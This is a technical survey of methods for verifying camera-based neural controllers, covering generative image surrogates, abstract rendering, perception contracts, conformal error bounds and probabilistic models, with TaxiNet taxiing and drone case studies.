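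*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bounds every pixel of splatted scenes with up to 750,000 blobs over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. Most rendering steps are sums and products that existing tools can bound, but sorting the blobs by distance is harder. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, bounding them separately allows all three colours at once, and the pixel may turn white. The paper therefore replaces sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs, which gives the same picture and tighter bounds.

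The same group extended the method to NeRFs and joined it to perception networks, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in a second paper called *Abstract Rendering*. A NeRF adds up colours along each line of sight, and everything in front dims what lies behind. The opacity of the front point therefore appears in every later term. If a verifier bounds the terms separately, it can assume a high opacity in one and a low opacity in another. Working from back to front avoids this, because each opacity then enters in a single step:

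colour = a × (own colour) + (1 − a) × (colour behind)

In one example with five points, the separate bounds allowed brightness from 0.780 to 1.029. The new order narrowed the range to 0.826 to 0.926, close to the range of 0.831 to 0.922 found in 10,000 random samples.

They then moved a camera in a full circle around an aeroplane, divided the circle into small intervals, and checked whether an image classifier always recognised the aeroplane. The classifier was correct on every sample in 96.0% of the intervals, and the verifier certified 74.5%. For a truck, the figures were 71.8% and 31.9%. They also tested a network that estimates position, which is closer to what a steering system needs. With the aeroplane as a splatted scene, the network's sampled errors stayed within 20% in 52.4% of the intervals, and the verifier certified 23.3%.

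The method assumes that the reconstructed scene matches reality, and the lighting comes from the original photographs. It also passes on a separate range for each pixel, which loses the relationships between neighbouring pixels, so the intervals have to be very small. The aeroplane test divided a circle of radius 40 m into 62,832 parts of about 4 mm each, whereas a cell in the taxiing grid is 17 cm wide. The test took 19 hours. Ji and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a controller.

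## What a proof about generated images says about real ones

A proof that uses generated images applies to a vehicle with a real camera only if the generator can come close to every image the camera might produce. Researchers have measured how close generators come on sample images and shown how a guaranteed limit on the difference would extend a proof to the real vehicle.

### The distance to the nearest generated image

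The first measure was the recall metric in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. A generator's recall is the probability that it can produce a randomly chosen real image. An exact match in all 128 pixels is very unlikely, so Katz and colleagues measure how close the generator can come. For a real image o taken at state s, they compute

d(o) = the smallest value of ‖G(s, z) − o‖ over all allowed z

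where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. This is a question about a network with few inputs, so the kind of verifier that bounds the steering angle can also answer it. The verifier finds the true minimum to within a set tolerance, whereas an ordinary gradient search might miss it.

They computed this distance for every training image. Recall at radius r is the share of images with d(o) below r, and a better generator reaches high recall at a smaller radius. In the supervised generator's worst match, the runway's edge line is at a slightly wrong angle. In the worst match of the generator with mode collapse, large parts of the centreline dashes are missing.

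The metric can rank generators, but it does not show how small the distance has to be for a proof about generated images to hold for real ones. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels have changed by about 0.09. In the tests by Julian and colleagues, well-chosen changes of at most 0.028 per pixel, a distance of at most 0.028 × √128 or about 0.32, took the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline. Images within 0.32 of generated ones could therefore cause a failure that a proof about the generated images rules out.

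The metric is also limited because it uses the same images that trained the GAN, all of which show one 200 m stretch of runway. These images contain no rain, so a generator's inability to produce rain doesn't affect its score. Unrealistic images don't worsen the score either, because extra generated images can only bring the generator closer to the real ones.

### A theorem that extends the proof to the camera

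Ma and colleagues made closeness the premise of a theorem. In the notation of the closed loop, P(x, e) is the real image at state x in scene e, and G(x, z) is a generated image. The premise is:

For every state x and every scene e, there is a z with ‖P(x, e) − G(x, z)‖ ≤ ε.

The premise requires every real image to be within ε of at least one image generated for the same state. The verifier must then check the controller on all images within ε of a generated image, including those that the generator can't produce.

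Let R_k be the set of states that the real vehicle can reach after k steps from a start x₀. Let Q_k be the corresponding set if the controller may receive any image from the balls. The theorem states that Q_k contains R_k for every k. The proof is by induction:

1. At step 0, both sets contain only x₀.
2. Suppose that Q_k contains R_k, and take any state x' in R_{k+1}. The real vehicle reached x' from some state x in R_k, after the camera produced an image o.
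3. The state x is also in Q_k. By the premise, o lies within ε of G(x, z) for some z.
4. The controller may therefore also receive o at x when it draws its images from the balls. It gives the same command, which leads to the same x', so x' is in Q_{k+1}.

If no Q_k contains an unsafe state, the real vehicle is safe. This implication still holds if the verifier replaces each Q_k with an over-approximation.

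The third step may need a different z each time, so the latent variables must be free to change during a run. A proof that holds z constant would need the stronger premise that a single z matches every image in a real run.

### From sampled starts to a probability

Ma and colleagues apply the theorem to one starting state at a time. They draw N starts at random, verify each, and infer how likely a new start is to be safe. If n of the N starts pass, then with confidence 1 − δ,

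Pr(safe) ≥ n/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the share in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. The inequality holds for any distribution of starts, as long as the sample is drawn from that distribution.

The experiments use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. If 1,900 starts pass, n/N is 0.95. The natural logarithm of 2/0.05 is 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/4,000 is about 0.03, so the probability of safety is at least 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. An exact binomial calculation would give about 0.94 from the same sample.

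The researchers call this guarantee semi-probabilistic because it is statistical about the starting state but covers the worst case over images. They argue that labelled driving data can show where vehicles start, but that the full variety of scenes is much harder to sample.

### The premise in four experiments

Ma and colleagues trained and verified controllers in four settings:

| Setting | Images for the generator | Image size | Safety requirement |
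|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing in X-Plane 11 | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | at most 12.5 m off the centreline |
| Lane following in CARLA | 20,000, from several towns and conditions | 8 × 16 | at most 1 m off the lane's centre |
| Lane following with a one-tenth-scale car in a model city | 400, labelled by hand | 8 × 16 | at most 1 m off the lane's centre |
| Drone flight in the AirSim simulator | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | altitude of 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch of at most 1.2 radians |

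The paper's abstract describes the aircraft task as landing, but the experiment is about taxiing. In all four settings, the new training method gave higher safety probabilities than three earlier methods. The drone's task is to avoid an obstacle, but its listed requirements do not mention collisions.

Only the model car uses a real camera. The researchers made its image generator by further training the one from CARLA on the 400 labelled images.

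They checked the premise on separate test images in every setting. For generators with 2 to 64 latent variables, they searched for the z whose generated image had the smallest mean squared error from each test image. The average error fell quickly with more latent variables. They point out that their gradient search can miss the best z, so the generator may be able to match an image more closely than the measured error suggests.

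The premise allows no exceptions, however, so ε must cover the largest error, not just the average. Suppose 999 of 1,000 test images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.1. The average is only 0.0011. For an image of 8 × 16 pixels, errors of 0.001 and 0.1 correspond to distances of 0.36 and 3.6, so ε would have to be at least 3.6. A ball of that radius includes images in which a dozen pixels have changed from black to white.

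Even the largest error on a test set would support only a statistical claim. If all 400 images of the model city had been test images and fallen within ε, one could be 95% confident that at most 0.75% of similar images fall outside it. That would still allow at least one such image in most runs of 200 steps.

The premise must also hold at every state the analysis reaches. The aircraft counts as safe up to 12.5 m from the centreline, but the generator's training images stop at 10 m, so it has to extrapolate beyond that. The same is true in CARLA, where the safety limit is 1 m and the training images stop at 0.8 m.

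It is also unclear whether the computations included the balls. The conference paper gives no value for ε and does not mention the balls when it describes how α,β-CROWN bounds the model's output at each step. An earlier version by Ma and colleagues, which covers three of the four settings, defines the balls as G(x, z) ± ε but also omits them from its description of the computation. If the verifier left out the balls, the reported probabilities apply to the generated images, and the theorem would extend those probabilities to camera images only if ε were 0.

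Including the balls would give every pixel its own range in addition to the latent variables, which could make many proofs impossible. Julian and colleagues made a controller fail by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, so no sound proof for that controller could allow arbitrary changes of up to that size from the starting state they used.

Ma and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise. In their single-step version, a small network expands the latent variables into a noisy image, and a second network predicts the noise to subtract. In the aircraft setting, the controller trained with the cGAN earned higher rewards and had higher verified safety probabilities than the one trained with the diffusion model. But each proof covers a different set of images, and a generator with less variety makes a proof easier, so these results do not show that the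 cGAN is closer to the camera.

The controller's training and final verification also use the same generator, so some of the improvement may not extend to real images. Repeating the verification with a second, independently trained generator would help test this.

### Which errors hide danger and which block proofs

If the generator leaves out real images, a proof can succeed even though the vehicle is unsafe. A proof can also fail for a safe vehicle because the generator adds images that no camera would produce.

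| Difference from reality | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| The generator misses some real views | too optimistic |
| The data lack some weather, lighting or places | too optimistic |
| Someone deliberately alters the image or the scene | too optimistic |
| The generator produces artefacts | too cautious |
| Latent values jump although real conditions persist | too cautious |

A generator can both produce artefacts and miss real views, and these errors do not cancel out. An artefact may block the proof for one cell while a missing view hides a failure in another.

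A view missing from the generator's output matters only if it leads to commands outside the computed range. If the perception network is equally accurate on wet and dry runways, the proof still holds for wet runways even if the generator never produces them. But testing whether the network is equally accurate requires images of wet runways.

An attacker can look for images that ordinary data never contain, such as a pattern of tape on the runway that imitates a centreline. A GAN trained on ordinary images is unlikely to produce them. Larger balls around the generated images would help with small attacks on the pixels. If every real image lies within 0.2 of a generated one and an attacker can change an image by at most 0.3, balls of radius 0.5 contain all the altered images. Katz and colleagues left the combination of generated variation and pixel noise to future work.

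Narrowing a latent range to remove artefacts can also remove real views, which can turn a conservative proof into an optimistic one.

The impossible sequences of latent values add more difficulty for some vehicles than for others. In a linear approximation of the taxiing aircraft's control law and motion, an error in the estimated position that switches sides at the worst moments takes the aircraft less than 1% further from the centreline than a constant error of the same size. The switching adds so little because the control law brings the aircraft back with almost no overshoot. It would have a larger effect on a vehicle that tends to swing from side to side.

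Failures found with a surrogate are easier to check than proofs, because engineers can recreate the scene and test the real controller. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogates to the camera, and that they used only simulated images.

### Comparing commands instead of pixels

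The images affect the vehicle's motion only through the controller's commands, so a generated image does not have to match the real one in every pixel. The theorem's premise can be restated accordingly:

For every state x and every scene e, there is a z with |C(P(x, e)) − C(G(x, z))| ≤ η.

The same induction works if the verifier widens each range of commands by η, as it does for a stand-in network with a bounded mismatch. For the taxiing aircraft, this adds uncertainty to one steering angle instead of 128 pixels. Engineers can also easily test η on recorded images, but they must repeat the tests for a new controller because it may react to different details.

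Geng and colleagues pursue the same goal when they train their deterministic world model. They define a good surrogate as one that minimises the average difference between the commands for real and generated images. In the 2026 version, they find the pixels that matter by covering one small patch of an image at a time and recording how much the command changes. They then give more weight in training to pixels whose patches have a large effect. This should reduce η, but a low average does not bound the largest difference. Their proofs also still concern the loop with the surrogate.

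Waite and colleagues point out that pixel distances can mislead. If a model places a sensor fault one pixel or one LiDAR ray away from its true position, the numerical error can be large even though the vehicle behaves the same. They propose three other ways to compare modelled and real measurements: by the estimated states, the commands, and the number of runs that end in a crash.

### Adding noise learned from the real sensor

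A generator trained in a simulator leaves out faults that occur only in a real sensor. In 2023, Waite and colleagues therefore split the sensor model into a clean measurement model, which comes from geometry or a simulator, and a noise model, which can be learned from recordings of the real system. This needs less real data than learning the whole sensor model, and the same clean model can be combined with different kinds of noise.

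The noise model depends on how the fault behaves. Blur and contrast change gradually, so a generative network can learn them. The reading from a reflected LiDAR ray jumps from the wall's true distance to the sensor's maximum range. A generative network is a continuous function, so it would also produce distances in between, which the sensor does not report. The researchers therefore used a classifier for the racing car's faulty rays.

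Over 2,000 test runs of the simulated car on a hill, the position estimates from modelled and original images differed by at most 0.09, which is 5% of the range of positions.

The racing car was a harder test because its noise model came from 115 real runs. On average, the modelled scans led to nearly the same steering as the real ones, but the largest differences covered the full steering range of 30°. The researchers had used all 115 runs for training, so they had no separate runs for testing. They simulated four of the earlier controllers with the noise model and compared the share of safe runs with the real results:

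| Controller | Safe runs, real car | Safe runs, simulated with learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% |

These figures are for the noise model later used in the proof. It correctly singles out the dangerous controller, but its results are better than the real ones in all four cases. Each controller had only about ten real runs, so chance could explain the first three differences, but it is a less likely explanation for the fourth. If 29% of the fourth controller's runs were really safe, the probability of ten unsafe runs in a row would be about 3%.

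Their proof is for controller 2 with the noise-removing network added, and they left a demonstration on the real car to future work.

### Bounding perception errors from recorded runs

Another solution is to bound the perception network's errors without modelling the images. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, took this route partly because they consider the real-world validity of generative camera models an open question. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions defined by several state variables. It works as follows:

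1. Record many runs with the controller that the vehicle will use, including the true states.
2. Divide the states into regions with different typical errors. For the racing car, most of the large errors occur near the corner.
3. For each run, find the largest perception error in each region.
4. Use conformal prediction to set a bound for each region. With 1,500 runs and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the bound is the 15th largest of these values.
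5. Compute the reachable sets, allowing any error up to the bound for the current region.

If there are five regions and each bound has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that a new run breaks any of them is at most 5%, so the whole run stays inside the reachable sets with a probability of at least 95%. The method uses the largest error in a whole run, so errors in successive images don't have to be independent.

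The researchers compared these bounds with the time-dependent bounds of an earlier method. They first tested a car on a hill, with blurred images that the perception network had not seen in training. With seven regions, the computed sets were 21% smaller in total than the earlier method's best result. Verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that overlaps several regions splits into cases. The gain was smaller for the racing car, where the total area was almost the same and the verified distance from the walls was 21 cm instead of 20 cm. On new test runs, the error bounds held in 95.2% of cases for the hill car and 97.5% for the racing car.

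All of these runs were simulated. The same method could use recordings of a real vehicle, but the guarantee would apply only to runs from the same distribution. A change in the weather could invalidate it, and so could a new controller, because the vehicle would reach different states. High confidence also requires many runs. If nine regions share the allowed failure probability equally, a 95% guarantee needs at least 179 runs, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 8,999.

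Conformal prediction could also support a proof that uses a generator. An engineer would measure how far the real commands in each recorded run went outside the generator's range and use these values to set η. The proof, widened by η, would then cover a new run under similar conditions with a known probability.

### Checking the assumptions during a run

None of these bounds account for conditions missing from the data, but a monitor on the vehicle might detect them. The theorem suggests that, for each new camera image, the monitor should search for the nearest generated image at the current state and raise an alarm if the distance is more than ε. For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor would search over two latent variables and compare images of 128 pixels, with a new image arriving only once a second.

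This monitor must get the aircraft's state from a source other than the perception network. Suppose the aircraft follows a painted edge line that looks like the centreline. The perception network reports that the aircraft is in the middle of the runway, and the generator can produce a similar image for that position, so the distance between the camera image and the generated one is small and the monitor raises no alarm. If the position came from an independent source, such as satellite navigation, the monitor would compare the camera image with generated images for the edge of the runway and find a poor match.

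The vehicle also needs a safe response to an alarm. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² with its wheels straight. It stops after 6.25 m. If it points 10° away from the centreline, it moves about 1.1 m sideways in that distance. An aircraft up to 8.9 m from the centreline can therefore stop on the runway if the alarm comes in time and the brakes respond at once.

The reachable sets can serve as a second test, and Waite and colleagues list online monitoring among the uses of these sets. If an independent measurement shows the vehicle outside the set computed for that moment, some assumption about the images, the perception errors or the equations of motion has failed. This test detects a failure later than a comparison of images does, because the vehicle must first leave the set.

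## Modelling the camera without a generative network

It is hard to show that a generator's images match the camera's closely enough for every state and scene, so some researchers do without a generator. They either calculate each image from the geometry of a known scene, or leave images out and work with the perception network's errors, setting limits on the errors or measuring how often each one occurs.

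### Projection equations as a neural network

In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance of

u = f X / Z

from the centre of the sensor, where f is the focal length. With f = 400 mm, the edge of a runway 20 m to the side appears 8 mm from the centre when it is 1,000 m ahead, and 16 mm from the centre at 500 m.

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) turned these equations into a ReLU network that models the camera on a landing aircraft. The scene consists of two lines, the edges of a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, and the camera produces black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. A ReLU network can't divide by Z exactly, so they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. This moves the division out of the camera model and into the equations of motion.

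The network then only has to find the pixels that each line passes through. A line crosses the side of a pixel if certain pairs of linear expressions have opposite signs. ReLU units can test this, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), and

|a + b| − |a| − |b|

is 0 if a and b have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. The test takes 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for the whole image, while the controller has only 256. Nobody has to train the camera network, because the geometry determines its weights.

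This network can't produce the same images as the pinhole camera in every case, although the paper states that it does. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, but a pixel in this camera jumps from 0 to 1, so the two must differ while a line is entering a pixel.

For the proof, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 regions. They calculated how much the command could vary within a region without breaking the safety property, and a verifier checked that it varied no more than that. The controller passed, with each region taking 76 seconds on average. The requirement was mild, however. It covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, and let the commanded pitch rate vary by up to 1.1 radians (63°) per second.

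### Camera positions that give the same image

A digital camera can move slightly without changing its image. A set of positions with identical images is an *image-invariant region*. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use these regions to verify a drone that flies through a computer-generated scene made of coloured triangles. The image stays the same as long as every corner of every triangle stays in its pixel. With a camera 49 pixels wide, like their drone's, a corner 10 m ahead stays in the same pixel over about 15 cm of sideways movement.

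The drone gets the same command everywhere in such a region. The procedure runs the network once per region, moves the region according to the command, and splits the result into new invariant regions. It repeats these steps until the drone has reached its target or hit something. The procedure needs no neural network verifier and gives an exact answer, either a proof that every run is safe or a real collision.

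The difficulty is the number of regions, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. Every corner in the scene also adds its own boundaries. The basic algorithm worked for scenes with about 100 triangles.

A later paper, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, makes larger scenes possible by computing one *interval image* for a set of positions. This image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values. The method also records a range of distances, because a pixel shows whichever object is nearest. If a red triangle 10 to 10.5 m away covers a pixel from every position, and a green one is at least 20 m away, the pixel is certainly red. If the red triangle covers the pixel from only some positions, the range must also include green and the background colour.

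The verifier α,β-CROWN then determines which directions, such as left, straight or right, the drone could take in response to images within these ranges. The procedure follows each of these directions. If a path hits an object, the procedure traces the colliding part back and splits it into smaller pieces to check whether the collision can really happen.

In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the earlier tool had found 22 invariant regions after more than nine hours and had not finished. The new tool computed the interval image in three minutes and proved the drone safe in 48 minutes. Its largest scene had 95,850 edges and took 76 hours.

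The two largest scenes were a weak test of perception, though. The interval images ruled out none of 1,209 possible directions in one and only 5 of 1,191 in the other. The proofs succeeded because almost no sequence of directions leads to a collision on that 10.5 m flight. In a scene with a pine tree and 11,091 edges, by contrast, the interval images left one direction at each of nine steps.

The proofs also cover only very small sets of starting positions, typically a cube about 1 cm wide. In one simple scene, the drone was safe from every starting position in the small cube but not from every position in a 3 cm cube. The tool did not reach a result within 20 hours for any of five longer flights of 25.5 m.

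All these geometric proofs require an exact description of the scene. A van missing from the model can change the image, as can a cloud that alters the colours. The drone's camera always points in the same direction, and nothing else in the scene moves. Habeeb and colleagues cite a test-track study in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, and 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) relaxes the requirement by adding geometric disturbances to the images and bounding their effect on the reachable sets.

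### Contracts for the perception network

A *perception contract* assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates from the perception network N. Mitra and colleagues describe the two conditions in the approach that Astorga and co-authors published in 2023:

- **Conformance:** N(P(x, e)) lies in M(x) for every relevant state x and every scene e in a stated set.
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if, at every step, it receives any estimate from M(x).

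The correctness condition involves no images or neural networks, so established methods for control systems can prove it. The simplest contract limits every error to the same radius, but a contract can also depend on the state or limit a combination of errors.

For example, errors of e_p metres in position and e_θ degrees in heading have the same effect on the taxiing aircraft's steering as a position error of e_p + 0.59 e_θ. An error that switches sides takes the aircraft less than 1% further than a constant one, so the contract

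|e_p + 0.59 e_θ| ≤ 9

keeps an aircraft that starts on the centreline within about 9.1 m in the linear approximation. TaxiNet's average errors would meet this contract, but it also has to hold for the worst image.

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) construct such sets from data in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They divide the states into pieces and, for each piece, fit a linear formula for the centre of the estimates. They then analyse the control program and choose the shape and size of the set around that centre so that the vehicle stays safe. The program verifier CBMC can check the control code with M in place of the camera and network. Finally, they measure how well M describes real estimates.

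This last step tests conformance but does not prove it. A proof would again require a definition of the images at each state, because conformance compares an estimate with the vehicle's true position, which is not part of the image. Researchers can therefore prove that the vehicle is safe if the contract holds, but they have only tests on sample images as evidence that it does.

If a contract fails in some conditions, researchers can exclude those conditions. The procedure for doing this starts with a wide range of conditions and computes a contract. If the contract doesn't conform or doesn't ensure safety, the procedure narrows the range and tries again. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses this procedure to find ambient light levels and sun angles at which an automated landing system is safe.

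A contract is harder to use during a run, because the vehicle doesn't know its true state x and can't look up M(x). *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) works backwards from the estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it under the contract. If the contract allows errors of up to 1 m, for example, an estimate of 8 m means a true position between 7 and 9 m. A risk heuristic then guides the correction.

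### Deriving the requirement from the controller

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automatically derives the weakest requirement on perception that still guarantees safety for a taxiing system modelled on TaxiNet's. The method first checks that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception. It then lets perception return any estimate, finds every sequence of estimates that leads to a failure, and excludes those sequences. A camera and perception network keep this aircraft safe if and only if they never produce an excluded sequence.

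The discrete taxiing model in Păsăreanu and colleagues' closed-loop case study is a small example. It has five bands of position across the taxiway, three headings and three commands: turn left, go straight and turn right. When the aircraft is in the far-left band and pointing left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left takes its heading past the 35° limit, so it has to turn right. The controller turns right for only five of the 15 possible estimates, so the requirement excludes the other ten in this state.

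As with a contract, nobody can prove that a real camera and network meet this requirement. It can serve as a specification for training and testing, or as a monitor that raises an alarm during a run. The monitor has no access to the true state, so it must use a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. This version excludes any sequence of estimates that would be dangerous for at least one possible course of the aircraft, so the monitor can raise alarms during safe runs.

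### Error probabilities from 11,108 images

A contract treats an error that occurs once in a million images like one that occurs every second. If a perception network rarely makes dangerous errors, a proof that allows them at every step will fail, even though the vehicle may be safe most of the time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and TaxiNet by a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known states and counted its answers in a *confusion matrix*. In 7,035 of the images, the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet's estimates for these were:

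| Estimated heading | Images | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 0.675 |
| Left | 2,139 | 0.304 |
| Right | 148 | 0.021 |

Similar rows cover the other two headings and the five positions. To keep the model small, the researchers treated errors in position and heading as independent. In this model, an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets the correct command, to go straight, with 61% probability. It turns right with 27% probability and left with 12%.

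The result is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The model checker PRISM can compute the probability of a failure in less than 0.1 seconds, however large the perception network is. The paper plots the results without listing the values, but the printed model gives these probabilities that an aircraft starting in the centre leaves the taxiway:

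| Moves | TaxiNet alone | With a run-time guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% |

About 99% of the departures without the guard are on the right. The first table shows why: TaxiNet's errors differ between left and right, which a single accuracy figure would hide. TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, and the controller corrects by turning right. Its estimates are also less accurate when the aircraft points right. In the far-right band with a right heading, it causes a dangerous command 20% of the time, compared with 1.6% in the mirror-image state on the left.

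The guard rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. It checks the network's internal values against rules that the researchers had extracted from a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule matched 755 of those images, and on every one TaxiNet's estimate of position was off by more than 1 m or its estimate of heading by more than 5°. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row.

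If each new image is an independent draw, a rejection rate of 17.9% gives ten rejections in a row a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But a shadow that caused the first rejection will probably still be there in the next image. A stretch of taxiway that TaxiNet misreads can also cause the same error many times in a row, while the model draws a new error at every step.

The probabilities are also estimates from a finite sample. TaxiNet never placed an aircraft from the far-left band on the right side of the taxiway, but the sample had just 398 images from that band, which is only enough to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in less than 0.75% of similar images. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but the tool could not compute them for more than three moves within two hours. The calculation also left out errors that never occurred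 in the data.

### Separate probabilities for light and dark

Lighting usually stays the same from one image to the next, so a single table for all conditions can be misleading. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images into a bright set and a dark set. TaxiNet estimated the correct heading band for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

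They then calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| First period, second period | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled, pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled row uses one table for all images, as if the light could change at random at every step. This overstates the danger tenfold in bright light and greatly understates it in the dark.

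Longer runs don't require a new analysis. For each period, the researchers compute a matrix A, with the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state without failing, and a vector b, with the probability of failure from each state. A period (A₁, b₁) followed by (A₂, b₂) then gives

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The second entry adds the probability of failing in the first period to that of surviving it and failing in the second.

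When the order of light and dark periods is unknown, a simpler rule bounds the probability of failure from above. Suppose a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's states holds at the start of a period, and every kind of period preserves it for the runs that don't fail. If the probability of failure in each period is then at most ε, the probability of failure over k periods in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, the bound for 20 periods is about 18%.

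This approach still needs a separate set of images for every condition that matters, such as fog.

### Comparison with GAN surrogates

The main differences from proofs with GANs are:

| | GAN surrogate | Scene geometry | Limits on perception errors | Error probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is modelled | images for each state | the camera and every object in the scene | acceptable estimates for each state | how often each estimate occurs |
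| Guarantee | safe for every image the generator can produce | safe from every start in a set, in one scene | safe if every estimate stays within the limits | probability of failure over a number of steps |
| Data needed | images with known states | an exact model of the scene | images with known states, to test the limits | representative images for every state and condition |
| Largest system treated | braking car with a convolutional and attention-based network | drone with 49 × 49 colour pixels, in a scene with 95,850 edges | discrete model of the TaxiNet aircraft; lane keeping and landing in simulators | TaxiNet, with 360 × 200 colour pixels |
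| Main assumption | the generator covers the real images | the real scene matches the model | the limits hold outside the test data | errors keep the same probabilities and are independent from step to step |
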